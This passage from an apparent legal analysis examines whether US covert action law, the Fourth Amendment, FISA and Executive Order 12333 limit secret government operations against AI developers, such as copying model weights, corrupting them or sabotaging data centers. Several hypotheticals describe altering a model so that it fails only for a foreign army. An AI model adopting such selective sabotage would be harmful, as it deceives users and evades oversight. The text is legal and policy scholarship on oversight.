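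A finding from the same week is firmer evidence, though on a narrower point. On December 1, 1981, three days before signing the order, the President approved paramilitary operations against Nicaragua. *Finding Pursuant to Section 662* (Reagan, 1981) covers an operation in a foreign country "(including all support necessary to such operation)." The parenthesis has no geographical limit, so it would naturally include buying equipment or training fighters in the United States. Even under Hughes-Ryan, then, a finding could extend to the domestic part of a foreign operation, though supporting a foreign operation from the United States is different from attacking a target there.

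The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) also supports this reading. Its explanation of the ban on influencing American politics mentions events "inside" the United States, which would be odd if the committee thought covert action could never take place there.

### How much foreign effect is enough

Andru Wall, a former military lawyer who argues for a broad military exemption, starts from a similar point. In *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate* (2011), he writes that a covert activity becomes a covert action when its "intended effect" is to influence conditions abroad. He adds that it is difficult to imagine a military operation abroad without some such influence.

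That last observation does not apply to domestic operations. Secretly shutting down a data center in Virginia might slow a bank in Frankfurt even if officials had no foreign aim. One way to tell such a side effect from a foreign aim is to ask whether officials would consider the operation a success if nothing changed abroad. If they would, the foreign effect is incidental.

Officials' stated reasons need not be the only evidence of their aims. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted to judge operations by their objective features, which here might include what an alteration to a model does and whom it affects. If a corrupted model worked normally for American customers and failed only when it processed a foreign army's supply orders, officials would find it hard to argue that they had no aim abroad.

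The requirement of an "identifiable" foreign policy objective is not part of the definition of covert action, but it can expose a weak justification. The committee expected the intelligence committees to obtain an analysis of the objective behind each finding as part of routine oversight. "Competition with China" would be a poor statement of that objective, whereas "delaying the Chinese navy's use of this model" would at least name a country and a change.

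Chesney doubts that such standards stop many operations. He writes that no genuine proposal would fail the older requirement that an operation be "important to national security." In his view, the requirement's real effect was to make the President take responsibility for the operation and give up the option of denying knowledge if it failed. Presidential accountability would matter at least as much for an attack on a building in Ohio.

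### Three operations

Suppose a foreign army's hackers have broken into an American developer's server in Oregon and are slowly copying the weights of its best model. CIA officers discover the theft. Without telling the developer, they corrupt the weights so that the army gets a useless copy, and they plan to deny any involvement.

The files are altered to keep a foreign army from getting a military tool. Preventing a change in an army's strength influences military conditions abroad, and the government's role is hidden. On the opposing reading, the operation therefore meets the statute's definition of covert action, even though every altered file is in Oregon.

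Spoiling a stolen copy probably still falls outside the statute because of the exclusion for traditional counterintelligence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence placed efforts to "frustrate intelligence collection activities by hostile foreign powers" inside that exclusion. Spoiling the copy fits that description fairly well, although secretly damaging the victim's own files is hardly traditional.

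As with the doctored model that the FBI lets a spy steal, the answer changes if the officers design the copy to fail once the army relies on it. Chesney points out that the committee never explained how to treat an operation that has a genuine counterintelligence purpose and also aims to influence events abroad, so a cautious lawyer would ask for a finding. If the developer had agreed to host the doctored files, the finding would also have to state that a third party was taking part.

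**Disabling an American company's data center in another country.** In this hypothetical case, an American cloud company owns a data center in Malaysia. Another country's navy uses a front company to rent computers there and runs the model that schedules its patrols on them. CIA programmers in Virginia send software that shuts down the data center's power supply, and everyone blames a faulty update.

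This is the easiest of the three cases. The aim is military and foreign, the government conceals its role, and nothing in the definition exempts American-owned property. No exclusion fits a CIA operation of this kind. If US Cyber Command carried it out, the 2018 law on military cyber operations would probably remove the need for a finding.

Before that law, officials found such cases difficult. Chesney recounts that in 2005 the military command responsible for Iraq and Afghanistan wanted to take down four jihadist websites. Their servers were in Western Europe and Southeast Asia, but large amounts of the data passed through legitimate servers in the United States. Chesney saw "no obviously correct answer" to whether an attack on a distant server could count as traditional military activity when the open fighting was in Afghanistan. The government reportedly set up an interagency screening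 process in which the President might make the final decision.

Suppose instead that the navy is not involved. An American developer is training a model in the same building, and officials want to stop the work because they fear the model will endanger people in the United States. Their ultimate aim is domestic, but the plan works by putting a large business in Malaysia out of action, so they also intend to change economic conditions there. The better view is that the plan still requires a finding. The President would then have to identify a foreign policy objective, and might not have one. Oddly, the statute could therefore block a secret operation in Malaysia while not covering the same operation in Virginia.

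In one hypothetical case, a company owned by a foreign government leases a data center in Ohio to train an AI model for its country's oil industry. To hold back that industry, American agents tamper with the data center's cooling so that the training keeps failing. The US government will deny any involvement.

The placement of "abroad" could matter here because the agents, the machines and the American landlord are all in the United States, but the economic conditions that officials want to influence are in another country. The exclusions would do little to exempt the operation. Sabotage is not intelligence collection or customary police work, and the counterintelligence exclusion would need some evidence of spying or another hostile act that the agents were trying to stop. The military cyber law does not cover physical tampering with a cooling system. Under the opposing reading, this operation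 would therefore need a finding.

Foreign ownership alone would not bring a secret act under the statute. If the same firm sold a chatbot to hospitals in Ohio, and officials sabotaged it to protect patients' records, they would be acting for a domestic reason, and the foreign owner's losses would be only a side effect. Lardner reported that Reagan's order withdrew certain safeguards from US corporations "directed and controlled by" foreign governments, such as the Soviet trading company Amtorg. That change made it easier to gather intelligence on such firms, but it did not make every action against them an attempt to influence conditions abroad.

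### When China is one reason among several

Officials who moved against an American developer would probably have more than one reason. They might, for example, secretly slow the development of its next model and justify this to one another as part of the competition with China.

The phrase could mean that officials expect Chinese spies to steal the finished model and pass it to the Chinese army, in which case the officials are trying to influence military conditions abroad. It could also mean that they want the developer to fall behind a rival that cooperates more closely with the Pentagon. That plan would rearrange American industry and might improve the country's position relative to China, but it need not change anything in China. If relative position counted as a condition abroad, a secret subsidy to an American chip factory could become a covert action.

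If officials actually have both a foreign and a domestic purpose, the foreign one should be enough to bring the operation under the statute, even if they care more about the domestic one. The exclusion for collecting intelligence depends on the "primary purpose," but the main definition of covert action does not contain that phrase. If a foreign purpose were not enough, officials could avoid the finding requirement by adding a domestic reason to any foreign operation. If they also hoped to frighten Congress into passing a law, the ban on influencing American politics would make the operation illegal.

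Software makes motives harder to separate. Chesney suggests that a slightly modified version of Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear facility, could send back information about the facility while giving its makers the option of causing damage later. Collection and sabotage might then both be primary purposes, or neither might be. A program hidden in an American developer's computers could likewise report on what Chinese hackers were stealing and corrupt the model on command. An agency could call the program collection when it was installed, but that label would no longer fit once someone gave the command.

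If government lawyers defended a secret operation by citing the threat from China or the President's power over foreign affairs, they would also be supplying evidence that it had a foreign purpose. It would then be awkward for them to claim that the operation was purely domestic, though they could still argue that an exclusion applied.

### Who decides what to call it

In practice the executive branch is the first to decide how to classify an operation, and often no one else gets to decide. Chesney thinks the meaning of the military exclusion is unlikely to come before a court and will instead come up repeatedly in dealings between the executive and Congress. Congress cannot take part in those dealings if it has never heard of the operation.

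Wall quotes John Rizzo, a former CIA lawyer, as saying that the way officials describe cyber operations "will dictate how they are reviewed and approved." If officials call an operation covert action, the President must sign a finding. If they call it intelligence collection, no finding is necessary, though a separate duty to inform the intelligence committees may apply. If they call it a domestic security measure, section 3093 does not apply.

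Presidents have guarded this freedom. When President George H. W. Bush signed the 1991 law, he said he would weigh "the historic missions of the Armed Forces" when judging whether a military operation counted as covert action. Chesney took this to imply that the President would make that judgment himself. Wall's reading of the acknowledgement test gives officials even more room. He argues that an operation might not be covert action even if the government intended to acknowledge it only two years after it ended, and that the government need not announce anything unless someone asks.

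Congress has had trouble pushing back. According to Chesney, the Senate Intelligence Committee believed in 2003 that it had reached an understanding with Stephen Cambone, the Pentagon's intelligence chief, that unacknowledged military activity would require a finding in any country where American forces had no open presence. The Pentagon resisted, with support from the Armed Services committees, and the final conference report denied that anyone had agreed to change the rules. Even the proposed rule would have had little effect inside the United States, where American forces are openly present.

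An operation can also stay secret through several sets of overseers. In 2009 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, learned of a program to train teams to kill al Qaeda leaders, which had run on and off for nearly eight years. He canceled it and informed Congress of it for the first time. That program's targets were foreign. An operation against an American company would have a weaker claim to be covert action, so it would be even easier to leave unreported.

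Officials have some reason to choose the stricter label. Chesney notes that telling Congress reduces the risk of a backlash if an operation goes badly. An agency lawyer who is unsure about the Ohio data center may prefer to get a presidential signature rather than risk having to explain later why there wasn't one. The ban on spending money without a finding also gives officials a reason to seek one, although it is a weak deterrent if the agency alone decides when the ban applies.

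### What the other side can answer

The history of the funding rule gives defenders of the border argument a good reply. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described Hughes-Ryan as a restriction on CIA actions "outside the United States." The committee said the new rule would keep that restriction and extend it to other agencies and other kinds of money, but did not mention extending it to actions inside the country. If lawmakers had meant the statute to cover operations against domestic targets, this was an obvious place to say so.

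In March 1981, presidential counselor Edwin Meese said Reagan would probably relax some restrictions on intelligence operations abroad, according to The New York Times' *Keeping the C.I.A. Away from Home* (1981). After the intelligence committees protested, the White House dropped a proposal to let the CIA infiltrate and influence purely domestic organizations. Lardner also quoted Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, of the Senate intelligence committee, as satisfied that the CIA's mission remained abroad. Moynihan, at least, did not share Edwards's view that the order had opened the country to secret operations.

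These replies suggest that leading lawmakers expected covert action to happen overseas. They do not show that Congress wanted a foreign-aimed operation to escape review because its target was in Ohio. A "purely domestic" organization is also different from a foreign government's company. Wall points out that the final negotiators did not adopt the Senate report in full and that such reports do not bind courts. Both points weaken the quotations on each side. The remaining evidence is the statute's text, in which "abroad" modifies "conditions." On balance, the opposing reading is right about the Ohio oil model, although neither Wall nor Chesney argues for applying the statute to a target on American soil.

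This argument applies to only a small part of the five test cases. The confidential order in case A will usually fail the requirement that the government's role be hidden, whatever the order's aim. Copying weights, as in case B, normally counts as intelligence collection unless officials mainly want to use the copy to influence another country. The sabotage in case C needs a presidential finding if its aim is foreign and no exclusion applies. The hidden influence in case E could also need a finding, for example if agents secretly pressed an engineer to delay software for a foreign army.

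Case D is less obvious. If the government secretly forced a company to adapt a model for a covert operation overseas, the company's work would be part of that operation, and the finding would have to disclose that a third party was involved. If the government wanted the same model to watch for fraud in American benefit programs, the statute would not apply, even though the compulsion could be just as secret and burdensome.

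## The case that ordinary law restrains the government more at home

A defender of the statute's limits can agree that most secret action against an American AI company requires no finding but argue that this leaves no gap. Abroad, a finding may be the only formal check on a secret operation, because foreigners outside the United States generally have no rights under its Constitution and no American judge has to approve operations against them. At home, the Constitution protects the company, breaking into its computers is usually a crime, and officials normally need a judge's permission to search. A finding would only add a report to a few legislators who cannot veto the operation.

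This answer is largely right about what officials may lawfully do, but it is much less convincing about whether anyone would find out if they broke the law.

### Searching a company

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures. To get a warrant, officials must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to believe they will find what they are looking for, and must describe precisely where they will search and what they will seize. Companies have this protection too. In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled for the Silverthorne Lumber Company after federal agents raided its offices, copied its papers and handed back the originals. The government could not use what it had learned from the copies, which suggests that a developer keeps its protection even if it still has its files.

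Officials cannot avoid the warrant requirement by calling a domestic threat a matter of national security. The main authority is the Supreme Court's *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), usually called the *Keith* case after the trial judge, Damon Keith. The government had charged three people with conspiring to destroy government property, and accused one of them, Plamondon, of dynamiting a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. When the defendants asked for any recordings of their conversations, Attorney General John Mitchell admitted that agents had overheard Plamondon on wiretaps he had approved without a warrant. Mitchell said he needed intelligence on domestic organizations that wanted to "attack and subvert the existing structure of the Government."

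Government lawyers argued that the wiretaps were for intelligence gathering, not criminal investigation, that judges lacked the knowledge to assess such threats, and that telling a judge and the judge's staff would lead to leaks. No justice voted to uphold the wiretaps. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the Court that judges regularly handle difficult subjects and already keep secrets in espionage and sabotage cases. A warrant application is also made in private, without an opposing party present. Powell added that if senior officials could not explain a threat to a court, one might doubt that they had probable cause. His reply would apply equally to officials who claimed that no judge could understand the dangers of an AI model.

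The ruling has limits. It concerned wiretaps, and Powell reasoned partly that secret listening threatens political dissent, which is less obviously at stake when agents copy a model's weights. He also expressed no opinion on surveillance of foreign powers or their agents. He invited Congress to write looser rules for domestic security cases, perhaps with a special court to hear applications. Congress created such a court in 1978, but only for cases involving foreign powers, so officials whose fears about a model are purely domestic still need an ordinary criminal warrant.

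Oddly, the rule in *Keith* clearly covers a purely domestic operation, which needs no finding under the covert action statute. A foreign aim makes an operation more likely to need a finding, but a foreign power's involvement takes it outside the *Keith* rule.

The government would not escape the warrant requirement just by mentioning China. In *Zweibon v. Mitchell* (1975), members of the Jewish Defense League, an American group that had targeted Soviet interests in the United States, sued over warrantless wiretaps. The government said the wiretaps protected the country against hostile acts by a foreign power, and the trial court agreed that no warrant was necessary. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed because the group was neither a foreign power's agent nor working with one. An American developer that simply competes with Chinese companies is in a similar position.

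The 1978 law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), covers cases where a foreign power is involved. A special court can approve wiretaps and secret physical searches inside the United States if the government shows probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. "Foreign power" includes an entity that a foreign government directs and controls, so it could cover the state-owned company training an oil-industry model in Ohio. If spies were stealing from an American developer, the court could approve a search of a device that one of them uses at the developer's offices, but the theft would not make the developer itself a foreign agent. The target may never learn of the search, since the government normally has to disclose a search only if it wants to use the results in a legal proceeding.

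Under FISA, a senior official must certify that a significant purpose of a physical search is to obtain foreign intelligence. A search meant only to disable a model would not meet that requirement, even though FISA's definition of a physical search includes intrusions meant to result in the "alteration" of information or property, which could be read to cover corrupting a model.

### Taking or wrecking its property

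A search warrant lets officials look for things and take them, but the government needs a different kind of authority to run a company's facilities or shut them down. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, a few hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. Defense officials swore that a stoppage would quickly cut weapons production.

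The Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself." No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected a proposal to allow such emergency seizures in 1947. Commanding the armed forces in a war abroad also did not entitle the President to take private property at home to keep production going, which Black called "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

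Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought presidential power was greatest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had taken no position, and weakest when the President acted against Congress's expressed or implied will. He put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already provided other ways to obtain goods or take over plants. Several statutes now let officials give orders to companies under stated conditions. A President who ignored those conditions and secretly took over a data center would probably be in the same legal position as Truman.

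Jackson also addressed the kind of argument that officials might make about competition with China. He was alarmed by the idea that a President, whose conduct of foreign affairs is often unknown to the public, could greatly increase his control over the country by sending troops on "some foreign venture." The danger would be at least as great if the venture were secret.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in dissent, argued that a President must be able to meet an emergency until Congress can act. Officials who believed a model was about to cause a catastrophe would make the same argument. But Vinson also noted that Truman had reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and later told lawmakers they could reject it. A President who kept an operation secret from Congress could not give lawmakers that choice.

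The Fifth Amendment adds two protections for property. The government may not deprive anyone of property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to object. In an emergency the hearing may come afterward, but officials who hide their responsibility for the damage offer no hearing. The government must also pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, so a developer could argue that the government owes it money for copying and using its weights.

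Compensation offers limited protection because it reduces the owner's financial loss but does not forbid the taking. It may also be harder to obtain when officials had no authority to act. In *Youngstown*, Justice Black noted that earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation for an unlawful taking, which was one reason the Court was willing to stop the seizure at once. If the government destroyed a model because it thought the model dangerous, it would probably argue that it had protected the public, not taken property for public use. Courts have often accepted that argument when police damage property.

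### How a lawful secret search works

Officials can legally search in secret, but they usually must first suspect a crime. An FBI agent sets out the evidence in a sworn statement, and a magistrate judge decides, without hearing from the target, whether there is probable cause. The owner of the place searched need not be a suspect. For example, a developer's servers might hold evidence about a customer who used a model for fraud, or about hackers who broke in.

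Normally the agents must leave a copy of the warrant and a list of what they took. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3103a, a judge may let them delay this notice if there is reasonable cause to believe immediate notice could lead to harm, such as the destruction of evidence. A warrant that allows delay must forbid the agents to take physical objects or, in most cases, stored electronic information, unless the judge finds a reasonable need. The agents must then give notice within 30 days, or by a later fixed date if the facts justify one. The judge may extend the delay, normally by no more than 90 days at a time, and the statute sets no limit on the number of extensions.

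These warrants are common. Courts issued close to 20,000 in fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021). More than 70 percent concerned drugs, and agents used fewer than 250 in terrorism investigations. In fiscal year 2023, judges denied only 73 of 16,987 requests, according to the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Prosecutors have reason to bring only requests they expect to win, so the low number of denials doesn't prove that judges approve everything. But an official with a plausible criminal case would probably get permission to search secretly.

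Congress receives yearly totals of these warrants but no advance notice of individual searches. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, a House committee approved a bill in November 2025, H.R. 6048, that would also require the Attorney General to report each year on the warrants' outcomes and any resulting arrests and convictions.

Courts have not settled whether the Constitution requires the government to eventually tell the target about a secret search. The Congressional Research Service describes two cases from before 2001 in which agents secretly entered suspected drug laboratories. One federal appeals court held that a warrant was constitutionally defective because it did not require notice within a short time. Another preferred to base the duty to give notice on the rules of criminal procedure, which Congress can change. Neither court excluded the evidence.

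**Remote searches.** A magistrate judge could traditionally approve most searches only within one court district, which made it difficult to search computers over the internet. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) describes a proposed amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure that took effect that December. A judge may now authorize remote searches outside the district if someone has used technology to hide a computer's location or, in certain hacking investigations, if the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

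**Gag orders.** Agents may not need to enter a developer's systems if a cloud provider stores its files. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, they can serve a warrant on the provider without having to notify the customer. A judge can also forbid the provider to tell anyone about the warrant, for as long as the judge considers appropriate, if disclosure would probably cause harm such as the loss of evidence. The provider can consult its lawyers and challenge the gag order in court, but it has less reason to fight than the developer does. The FBI can impose some gags without first asking a judge, through national security letters, but it can use these letters to obtain only limited records, such as a customer's name and phone billing details, and not model weights.

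### The FBI's 2021 server operation

One case shows how far a judge may let the government go on private computers. In early 2021, hackers exploited previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, a program that many organizations use to run their own email. They left behind web shells, small files that let an intruder control a server remotely. Microsoft attributed the first attacks to Hafnium, its name for a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored. Many owners removed the web shells after Microsoft revealed the flaws on March 2, but the Justice Department (2021) reported that hundreds remained on American servers at the end of the month.

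The FBI decided to remove one early hacking group's web shells without first asking the servers' owners. The Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021) includes the FBI's application to a court in Houston. In it, an agent explained that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the shells themselves, because the files were hard to find or the owners lacked the technical skill. The agent relied on the new rule for remote searches, on the grounds that the hackers had "damaged" the servers in the legal sense, by impairing the integrity of their systems, and that the servers appeared to be in at least eight districts.

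The FBI planned to connect to each web shell with a password, copy the web shell as evidence, and send a command that made the server delete it. Agents had tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert on the code. They asked for 14 days of access starting April 9 and for permission to delay notice until as late as May 9. The warrant did not allow them to copy anything else or change how the servers worked.

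On April 13, after finishing the operation, the government asked the court to unseal most of the documents and announced what it had done. The FBI began notifying the owners by email or through their internet providers. It had not repaired the flaws or looked for other malicious software, so the owners still had to do both.

Law firm Alston & Bird's *U.S. Takes Unprecedented Action to Disrupt State-Sponsored Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange* called the method an apparently novel approach for the FBI. Rule 41 allows agents to search computers and to "seize or copy" information, and the FBI treated deleting a file as part of seizing it. That reading is easy to accept when the file is a hacker's tool that the computer's owner would want gone, but it would be much harder to accept if the file were the owner's product.

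Later operations went beyond deletion. In 2024 the FBI removed malicious files from routers that Russian military intelligence was using and changed the routers' firewall rules to keep the Russians out. The Justice Department described these changes as reversible. In April 2026 the FBI announced Operation Masquerade, which covered routers in more than 23 states. Russian officers had changed where the routers looked up internet addresses, and the FBI's commands reset those settings. The Justice Department said the operation did not affect the routers' normal functions or collect the content of legitimate users' communications. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* reported that the owners of the thousands of affected devices did not know beforehand.

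The newest example came on November 12, 2026, when the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) announced the court-approved removal of Gootloader, a malicious program, from more than 100 servers, including hacked websites. Criminals had used Gootloader to infect at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and had sold access to some of them to ransomware gangs.

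These cases support the view that domestic law is demanding. The FBI went to a judge even to help the owners of the computers, and the 2021 warrant limited it to a narrow task. If agents need a warrant to delete a hacker's file from a company's mail server, it is hard to see how they could lawfully wreck the company's own work without one. But officials could also cite these cases to support broader operations. Judges have now approved secret changes to private machines whose owners had done nothing wrong, and the changes have expanded from deleting files to altering settings.

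### What the courts never see

The judge in Houston learned about the 2021 operation because the FBI chose to ask for a warrant. No server owner was there to question the FBI's account of the tests or suggest a safer method. If officials decide that they don't need a warrant, or know that they could not get one, a judge may never be involved.

The wiretaps in *Keith* came to light only because the government prosecuted someone it had overheard. Powell wrote that review afterward "would never reach the surveillances which failed to result in prosecutions." He therefore required approval beforehand, but that works only if officials ask for it. Officials who secretly copy weights to study them or sabotage a training run have no reason to reveal it by prosecuting the developer.

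Justice William Douglas, who agreed with the majority, thought that other safeguards, such as damages suits, bad publicity and political pressure, may deter an open raid but are ineffective against secret wiretapping "of which their victims are totally unaware." These safeguards would also be ineffective in case C if the developer believes that a faulty pump ruined its training run.

A company that suspected the government would still face several barriers. To sue in federal court, it needs standing, so it must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they often spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to monitor. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they could not show that the government had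 intercepted their communications or was certain to do so. It added that the possibility that nobody else could sue was not a reason to find standing. A developer whose cooling system had burned out could easily prove an injury, but it might not be able to show that the government was responsible.

The government can also withhold the evidence that would fill this gap. Under the state secrets privilege, it may refuse to produce information in court if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court endorsed the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the Air Force refused to give the widows of three civilians its report on the plane crash that killed the men. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a prison in Poland, although this had been widely reported. A developer might therefore be unable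 to make the government confirm an operation against it, even after the press had reported the operation.

Suits for damages against individual officers have become much harder to win. In *Keith*, Douglas could cite *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents*, decided a year earlier, in which the Supreme Court let a man sue federal narcotics agents over a warrantless search of his home. The Court has since nearly stopped extending that decision. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border accused a Border Patrol agent of throwing him to the ground and retaliating when he complained. The Court refused to let him sue for damages under the Constitution. It held that judges should not create such a remedy if there is any reason to think Congress might be better placed to decide, and it treated national security as one such reason. A suit over secret action against an AI company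 would almost certainly fail that test.

Even where a suit is possible, officials are usually immune from damages unless they violated clearly established law. In 1985 the Court ruled that Mitchell was immune for another warrantless domestic wiretap because he had authorized it before *Keith* settled the question. Officials who interfered with model weights could likewise argue that no court had considered anything similar. The company could sue the government itself for some wrongs, such as trespass, but the Federal Tort Claims Act bars many claims based on officials' discretionary decisions. An injunction could stop ongoing interference, but only if the company knew about it.

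18 U.S.C. § 1030 makes it a crime to break into or intentionally damage most computers without authorization, but subsection (f) exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. Officials who disabled a dangerous model would probably call their work protective.

The exemption covers only "lawfully authorized" activity and does not itself authorize anything, so officials still have to find their authority elsewhere. *Keith* supports this reading. The government relied there on a clause in the wiretapping law that preserved the President's constitutional powers, but Powell held that the clause conferred no power and had "simply left presidential powers where it found them." But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute federal officials, and its own lawyers may have approved the operation.

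A defender of the view can fairly reply that the finding procedure has the same weakness, as the Iran-Contra affair showed. People prepared to violate the Fourth Amendment may not hesitate to break a reporting rule. This is a good reason not to expect too much from extending the statute. But many officials would comply, including some whose lawyers had wrongly told them that they needed no warrant. A reporting duty would let at least a few people outside the executive branch question that advice before the operation began.

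### Copying the weights

In case B, what officials may do depends mainly on why they want the weights. If they have probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime, they can get a warrant, copy what it covers and delay telling the developer. They could also serve the warrant on a cloud provider and obtain a gag order. A judge would have to approve this secret domestic action, but the president would not have to make a finding.

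Officials cannot get an ordinary criminal warrant just because they want to know whether a model is dangerous, since building a powerful model is not generally a crime. Wanting a spare copy in case the developer later refuses to cooperate does not justify a warrant either. They could ask the developer for access or look for a statute that lets them demand it. Without permission or such a statute, breaking into the developer's network would probably violate the Fourth Amendment, and the exemption in the computer crime law would not help, because nothing would have lawfully authorized the break-in.

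A hacking investigation could blur this distinction. Suppose foreign spies planted malicious software on a developer's servers in five districts. The FBI could seek a remote-access warrant to find and remove it, as it did in 2021, and might need to copy some model files to see whether the spies had altered them. It would then lawfully hold a copy of those files, at least for a time. A careful judge would limit what agents could do with the copy, because collecting it as evidence of a break-in would not entitle an intelligence agency to use the model. But the judge would have to think of that limit without hearing from the developer.

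Recruiting an employee is the least certain route. The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect people who tell their secrets to someone who turns out to be an informant. An engineer who describes a model to the FBI has probably not conducted a search, but one who copies the weights at the FBI's request is more like an agent of the government. The company can also argue that the engineer's access for work did not include permission to hand over its most valuable property.

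### Sabotage

The view is most persuasive for case C. No warrant procedure allows officials to ruin a lawful business's equipment and blame an accident. Corrupting the weights interferes with the developer's property, so it is very likely a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, and concealing the government's role denies the developer any hearing. *Youngstown* would be a serious obstacle to any claim that the President could order this without authorization from Congress. Separate rules limit what the CIA and the armed forces may do inside the country.

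An emergency might change part of that answer. If a model were attacking hospital networks and agents had only minutes to act, they could probably enter a data center without a warrant and cut its power. Courts accept exceptions to the warrant requirement when there is no time to find a judge. But once the power is off, the emergency is no obvious reason for officials to claim falsely that a transformer failed.

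The sabotage in case C is therefore almost certainly unlawful, whether or not the covert action statute covers it. The developer is also least likely to go to court in this case, because it would be occupied with replacing the cooling system.

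## Rules for intelligence agencies and the armed forces at home

The President would normally assign a secret operation abroad to the CIA. *Executive Order 12333* reserves covert action for the CIA in peacetime unless the President determines that another agency is more likely to achieve the objective. Inside the United States, the law restricts the CIA more than the FBI in acting against a company, and the armed forces face their own restrictions. These rules determine which agency, if any, could carry out cases B, C and E. Separate reporting duties determine whether anyone in Congress would be told of the operation, and the broadest of them applies whether or not the operation has a foreign aim.

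### The CIA's domestic bar

The 1947 law that created the CIA denied it police powers because some lawmakers feared that a central intelligence service could become a secret police force. The ban remains almost word for word in the U.S. Code, which provides that the agency's director "shall have no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions."

The ban restricts what the CIA does more than where it does it. The agency has its headquarters in Virginia, trains staff in the United States and interviews Americans who volunteer what they saw on trips abroad. In 1975 a commission led by Vice President Nelson Rockefeller investigated the CIA's domestic activities. The commission's *Legal Analysis* concluded that all the agency's functions "must relate in some way to foreign intelligence."

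The statute does not define "internal security functions," but if a CIA team corrupted a developer's model to protect Americans from it, that would be hard to describe as anything else. The agency would have a better argument that the ban did not apply if it tampered with a data center in Ohio to hold back another country's oil industry. The ban therefore applies most clearly to the purely domestic operations that section 3093 does not cover. A foreign aim makes the ban less clearly applicable, but it also increases the chance that the President must sign a finding.

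The CIA has used a foreign rationale to justify collecting information on Americans at home before. In August 1967, it set up a Special Operations Group to find out whether foreign governments were behind American protests against the Vietnam War. The group's work, known as Operation CHAOS, lasted until 1974. According to the Church Committee's final report (1976), the CIA opened files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups, and built an index of about 300,000 names. The agency repeatedly told the White House that it had found no significant foreign control of the protests, but kept collecting information. The Rockefeller Commission accepted that looking for foreign links was a proper task for the CIA, but found that parts of the operation had unlawfully exceeded the agency's authority.

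CHAOS mostly gathered information, so it resembles case B more than case C. The ban on internal security functions was in force throughout, but no one outside the executive branch checked whether the foreign rationale still held. The public learned of CHAOS from a newspaper report by Seymour Hersh, more than seven years after the operation began. Officials would have a similar rationale if an AI developer had foreign researchers and customers.

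### What Executive Order 12333 allows at home

Reagan's order repeats the ban on internal security functions and sets limits for the whole intelligence community, 18 agencies and offices that include the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI's intelligence branches. President George W. Bush's 2008 revision left the limits on domestic searches and surveillance unchanged, according to the *CLPO Information Paper on 2008 Revision to EO 12333* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the community.

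Many of these limits protect "United States persons," a term that includes any company incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls it. The FBI is the only intelligence agency that may search property in the country without consent, with two narrow exceptions for military personnel and for foreigners' belongings already in the CIA's possession. The CIA may not conduct electronic surveillance in the country except for training, testing and countermeasures against hostile surveillance.

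Copying model weights over a network does not fit these categories neatly. The order defines electronic surveillance as acquiring a nonpublic "communication," and a file of weights stored on a server is not obviously one. But another provision covers most such cases. If the police would need a warrant to use a technique, the Attorney General must approve its use for intelligence purposes and find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and an ordinary American developer is neither.

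An agency would also struggle to justify wanting the weights. The order defines foreign intelligence as information about foreign governments, organizations or persons, or about international terrorists. The capabilities of a model built in San Francisco do not fit that definition. Agencies other than the FBI may not collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of United States persons. If a foreign army had begun using the model, an agency could more easily justify its interest, but the rules on searches would still apply. In case B, then, the FBI is the only intelligence agency that could break into an American developer's network under the order, and it would normally need a court's permission.

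The order leaves agencies several easier ways to learn about a model. They may buy services from American companies without revealing that they are the customer, so an agency could open an account under a cover name and test the model as any customer would. They may also lend equipment and experts to other departments, if the lending agency's general counsel approves each use of its experts. NSA specialists could therefore help FBI agents copy files under a warrant.

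A developer that sells to an intelligence agency also loses some protection. Normally only the FBI may physically follow a United States person inside the country for intelligence purposes, but the order makes an exception for an agency's contractors and their present or former employees. The agency would still need internal procedures the Attorney General had approved.

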